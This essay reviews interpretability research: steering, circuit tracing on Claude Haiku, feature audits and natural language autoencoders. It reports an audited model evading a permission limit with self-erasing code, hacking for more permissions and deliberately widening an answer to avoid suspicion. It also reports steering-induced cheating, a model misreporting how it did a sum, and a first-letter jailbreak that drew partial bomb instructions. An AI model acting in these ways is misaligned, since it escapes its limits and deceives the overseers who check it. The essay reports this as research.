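Trott asked whether Anthropic could have produced Golden Gate Claude with a clever prompt instead. Templeton and colleagues had made only a small comparison with another method, covering seven concepts. For each concept, they built a steering vector by subtracting the average internal vector on a few counterexamples from the average on a few examples. These vectors worked as well as the features for two concepts and gave no useful control for the other five. The researchers warned that vectors built from more examples might match or beat features.

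*AxBench* (2025) tested this on a larger scale. The steered model has to follow ordinary instructions while working in a given concept, such as baseball. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for using the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 for any of them makes the overall score 0. A model that ignored the question and talked only about a bridge would therefore score 0. Prompting and some simple steering methods did much better than features.

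Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They suspected that many features had poor labels, so they matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept at most the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a strength for each feature separately, while the original benchmark had used one setting for all. On several forums, these features did about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power than full fine-tuning.

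Prompting still had the best overall scores, so the answer to Trott's question is mostly yes. On the concept grade alone, however, steering with features scored nearly as high. This suggests that steering brought in the right subject but made the responses less fluent or less faithful to the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled" damage. They think it is less suited to products than to research, where it can confirm what a feature represents.

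### Features in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic used features to examine a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reported the results in its system card, which describes the model's behaviour and risks. The Cambridge astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris reviews these findings in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026). In one episode, the model got around a limit on its permissions with code that erased itself. In another, it came across the correct answer and deliberately gave a wide confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active in these episodes.

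This is close to what Lee hoped for, and it is the best evidence so far that features can help with safety. But explaining an episode researchers have already identified is easier than detecting one among millions of ordinary conversations, where false alarms also matter.

Anthropic also used emotion vectors, built from stories about each emotion, and their labels were a problem too. Peiris argues that a "desperation" vector may instead track having few options left, since people describe such situations in emotional language. In earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, boosting that vector made the model cheat more on tasks, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to the concealment episodes, for which the system card reports features but not emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were active, monitoring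 emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

Scott Alexander describes a failed attempt to prevent bad behaviour in a 2026 overview of interpretability for the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions, and features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. When Anthropic blocked those features, the model became more aggressive. It had apparently been using them to recognise a danger and hold back, so blocking every feature with an alarming label could make a model less safe.

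Alexander also doubts that developers could solve the problem by penalising a concept during training. If the concept helps the model earn reward, the penalty can cause training to move it to a different direction, where the original detector no longer finds it.

### How Trott and Alexander judge the field

Trott was hopeful about sparse autoencoders and called their use on large models potentially exciting, but was unsure whether the wider project would succeed. Trott thought language models might prove as hard to explain as brains, although researchers can experiment on them much more freely. Trott also wanted evidence that findings from one architecture, or from models trained mainly on English, apply to other models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and Trott replied that researchers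 were still a long way from that.

Alexander is more disappointed, calling the features "muddled and subjective" in the overview and saying that attempts to use them, for instance in lie detection, generally failed to beat simpler methods. The deception study on Gemma fits that description. But Alexander goes too far in saying that strategies that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones. Boosting the addition feature in Sonnet, a commercial model, made the model add where it should have multiplied.

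Alexander accepts that autoencoders are good enough for some everyday work, and the audit of Mythos Preview used them alongside simpler tools. One of these was a linear probe, which Anthropic used to check whether the model recognised that it was being tested. The probe found signs of this in 8 to 17 percent of cases. When OpenAI's design for GPT-6 seemed to weaken the model's written reasoning, some people suggested using interpretability to monitor the model instead. Experts in the field replied that their methods weren't yet good enough. Alexander thinks the current tools can "help around the edges" but that nobody should rely on them as a solution.

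## 2025 and 2026: Circuit tracing and Lee's view of the limits of understanding

Steering can show that a feature affects Claude's answer, but not how features work together to produce it. Anthropic took up that problem in two papers published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a way to follow one prompt through a model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model that Anthropic then offered to customers. Lee doesn't appear to have written about either paper, but later that year gave a view on how far anyone can understand complex systems in a review of a book about the dangers of AI.

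### How circuit tracing works

The sparse autoencoders of 2024 took a vector apart and rebuilt it. Ameisen and colleagues used a related network called a transcoder, which takes the vector entering a feed-forward step and learns to predict what the step will add. Its features can therefore replace the neurons, and researchers can trace how one feature feeds into another.

In their version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. For layer 3, the predicted output is:

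**ŷ**₃ = D₁₃**a**₁ + D₂₃**a**₂ + D₃₃**a**₃

Here **a**₁ lists the activations of the features that read from layer 1, and D₁₃ contains the directions that those features add at layer 3. Training again balances the prediction error against a penalty on active features. Because a feature can write to several layers, one feature can replace a series of nearly identical features in successive layers, which makes the resulting circuits much simpler.

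The researchers replace the neurons throughout the model with these features and call the result a replacement model. The one for Haiku has 30 million features and is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement picked the same next word as the original 50 percent of the time, although the researchers had left out the words that the original predicted easily.

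For each prompt they study, they therefore patch the copy. They add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they fix the attention patterns to those of the original model. The patched copy then gives exactly the original output for that prompt. The patches guarantee this match, so it doesn't prove that the copy reaches the answer in the same way as the original.

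The researchers use the patched copy to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next words. A link's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection. For example, if a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a Texas feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature's input. If the only other link contributes −0.5, the total is 1.5. The contributions can be added like this because the researchers have fixed the attention patterns.

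A short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links can remain. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand and give each group a label such as "Texas". The grouping takes judgement, and because the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. After settling the groups and labels, the researchers test the hypothesis by suppressing or swapping groups of features in Haiku itself.

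### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", to which it assigns a probability of 98 percent. A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The prompt never mentions Texas, so features for Texas would be a sign that the model identified the state first.

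The graph contains such features. The features for Dallas, with some help from those for "state", activate a group for Texas. The word "capital" activates another group that makes the model more likely to name some capital. Together, the two groups raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features, which promote that word. The Dallas features also activate the "say Austin" features directly, so some of the answer does look like a memorised association.

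When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features became less active too, and the model named other state capitals, chiefly Albany and Sacramento. When they suppressed "say a capital", it stopped naming capitals. They also ran similar prompts about other places, collected the features that stood for the state or country, and put those in place of the Texas features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports five such swaps:

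| Features swapped in | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia (the US state) | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still asked about Dallas each time. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain why Haiku answered "Sacramento", so the swaps are good evidence that the Texas step matters. Méloux and colleagues' warning about random networks also applies to causal experiments, so they want researchers to test each explanation against a definite alternative, as the Dallas experiment does.

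The result resembles the capital-city vectors in Lee's earlier articles. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one vector could produce Warsaw or Beijing, depending on the country in the prompt. In Haiku, the "say a capital" features stay in place while the researchers change the state. Unlike GPT-2, whose prompt named the country, Haiku first had to infer Texas from Dallas. Haiku also used many features and several parallel routes, while Lee described a single vector in GPT-2.

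The strengths in the table are another reason to doubt Lee's 2024 suggestion that one vector works for every country. The researchers had to amplify the new features much more when those features didn't represent a US state, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into this circuit. Five successful swaps also don't show how often swaps succeed, and the GPT-2 vector had usually failed when researchers tried it on a full list of countries.

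### Rhymes, languages and sums

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected Haiku to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line also dropped the word "like", so the features had influenced more than the last word.

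In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the line ended with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. One odd result was the line "who tried to be helpful and green" in a verse about a bot named Claude. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the plans.

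To study how Haiku handles different languages, the researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were important enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had already responded to several languages in 2024, but this experiment also showed that Haiku uses shared features to work out the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a separate comparison using translated paragraphs, in which Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

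Haiku uses a less familiar method to add 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Yet when the researchers asked Haiku how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active just before the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's founding year and the volume number determine the year of publication, so predicting the year requires the same addition. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This result is difficult to reconcile with the view that a model only recalls which words tend to follow others.

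### What the graphs leave out

These examples are among the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained researcher usually understood the overall picture within one or two hours but needed more time to test it. That is practical for a sentence about Dallas, but not for the thousands of words that a newer model may write while reasoning.

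The method also leaves attention largely unexplained. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, they can follow information as it moves from one word to another, but they can't explain why the model moved it. The Redwood study of Mary and John did almost the reverse, explaining attention heads and setting aside the feed-forward steps. The graphs are incomplete even for successful examples. In the prompts about the opposite of "small", the "opposite" features work partly by changing what attention heads attend to, and the graph doesn't show that step.

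In May 2025 Anthropic released software that makes attribution graphs for popular open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Outsiders can now test the method on those models but can't rerun the Haiku experiments, because Anthropic hasn't released that model's weights.

Lindsey and colleagues are just as cautious about safety. They think graphs could one day help audit models for deception or hidden goals, but that the current method would very likely miss an important computation. Finding no problem with this method would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

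### Lee on systems nobody can fully understand

Lee reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone. He disagreed in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, but accepted more of their argument than the article's title suggests.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow an AI model rather than craft it, without needing to understand what develops inside. They conclude that people won't be able to design models that predictably follow instructions or put human values first. Lee calls this argument correct, and it fits the 2023 primer's account of training.

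Lee then uses the same argument against the book. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligent AI might need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. But living things are also products of a long, blind process, and Lee thinks some such systems are too complex for anyone ever to "fully understand or control". Even a superintelligent AI would have to run experiments, which are slow and often surprising. Lee thinks the same of wars, elections and cultural change. He doesn't list language models, but his point is about systems that people have grown rather than crafted, so it is natural to include them.

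Lee's case for human control therefore doesn't depend on understanding AI. He argues that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which wouldn't want to give up their power. People could also ask other AI models for advice. Lee compares this to playing chess against a computer, where you have about an even chance if you run your own copy of the program and follow its advice. Rival companies would probably have similar models within months, so the important contest would be between the best AI and "humans advised by the second-best AI".

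This last argument is in tension with what Lee concedes about training. People can trust a chess program as an adviser because it reliably plays to win. If they can't make a model follow instructions predictably, they can't assume that the second-best AI is on their side. Lee replies that prompting and fine-tuning already change how models behave, and that people will probably still be able to give copies of leading models different goals. That may be enough if the models fail in different ways, but it is less reassuring if similar training has given them similar faults. Checking for such faults is one of the main things researchers hope to use interpretability for.

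### How much understanding is enough

The review doesn't mention interpretability, but it is compatible with Lee's hope in May 2024 that the features in Claude would lead to safety tools. A system can be too complex to understand fully while parts of it are simple enough to explain, and a tool may need only those parts. Lee lists antibiotics among the achievements of human intelligence, and doctors used them successfully long before anyone could have fully explained a bacterium. In 2023 Lee and Trott thought complete understanding of language models might take decades, but the review suggests that it may never come.

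The Haiku study includes a case where partial understanding of a model looks useful. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Haiku therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku consistently answered that he played chess. The same fault seems to arise without interference when a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person. That gives developers a specific cause of false answers to work on, even though most of Haiku remains unexplained.

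Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants much more than this. In a 2025 essay, he called people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, and argued that researchers might be able to fix it before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Lee agrees that developers don't understand what they have built, but he thinks rivals and material limits will keep any one AI in check, in which case researchers would face no such deadline. If future models become as powerful as Amodei expects, though, a method that works on a quarter of short prompts is far from sufficient.

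Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, now has a more modest view of what the field can achieve. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Nanda for its podcast, describes this as a change of heart. Nanda still thinks the field is very useful, but in a different way than before, and sees a risk that people will treat it as a complete solution. Nanda's view seems the most sensible reading of the Haiku results, because the researchers learned real things about the model, but not enough for anyone to certify it as safe.

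Researchers are still far from fully understanding leading models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in October 2026 that they understand less than 0.01 percent of these models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Hilton was responding to Cammarata's claim that neurons are mostly readable. There is no agreed way to calculate such a percentage, but the figure is a useful corrective to the idea that understanding a few circuits well means understanding the whole model.

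A newer method makes partial understanding easier to obtain. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which it describes as training Claude to translate its thoughts into readable text. They work like sparse autoencoders, except that the middle stage is a written explanation instead of a list of active features. One part of the system describes a vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Words are more flexible than a fixed dictionary of features because a sentence can name any London borough, including those for which Sonnet's sparse autoencoders had no feature.

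The researchers tested this on the starving rabbit poem. Philipp Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that they edited the explanation of the vector at one point in the poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions into vectors, subtracted the original from the edited one, and added the difference to the model at that point. About half the time, Claude then wrote "mouse" or "house" where it would have written "rabbit" or "habit". The other attempts produced stranger lines, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

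So the explanation contained information that Claude was using, but some statements in such an explanation could still be false. Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was fluent and wrong. The new method has a safeguard that simply asking Claude lacks, because the system must be able to rebuild the vector from the text. But a text could pass that test and still include some false details that a reader couldn't easily spot.

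The Haiku study also partly supports Lee's doubts about training. Haiku would normally refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but it started to explain when a prompt had it spell out "bomb" from the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". According to Anthropic, it kept going partly because features that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to finish its sentence, and then it refused. Its safety training had made a refusal likely but not dependable, which fits the part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that Lee accepted. The case also makes Lee's alternative look less secure, since a model trained to defend people might fail similarly in an unusual situation.
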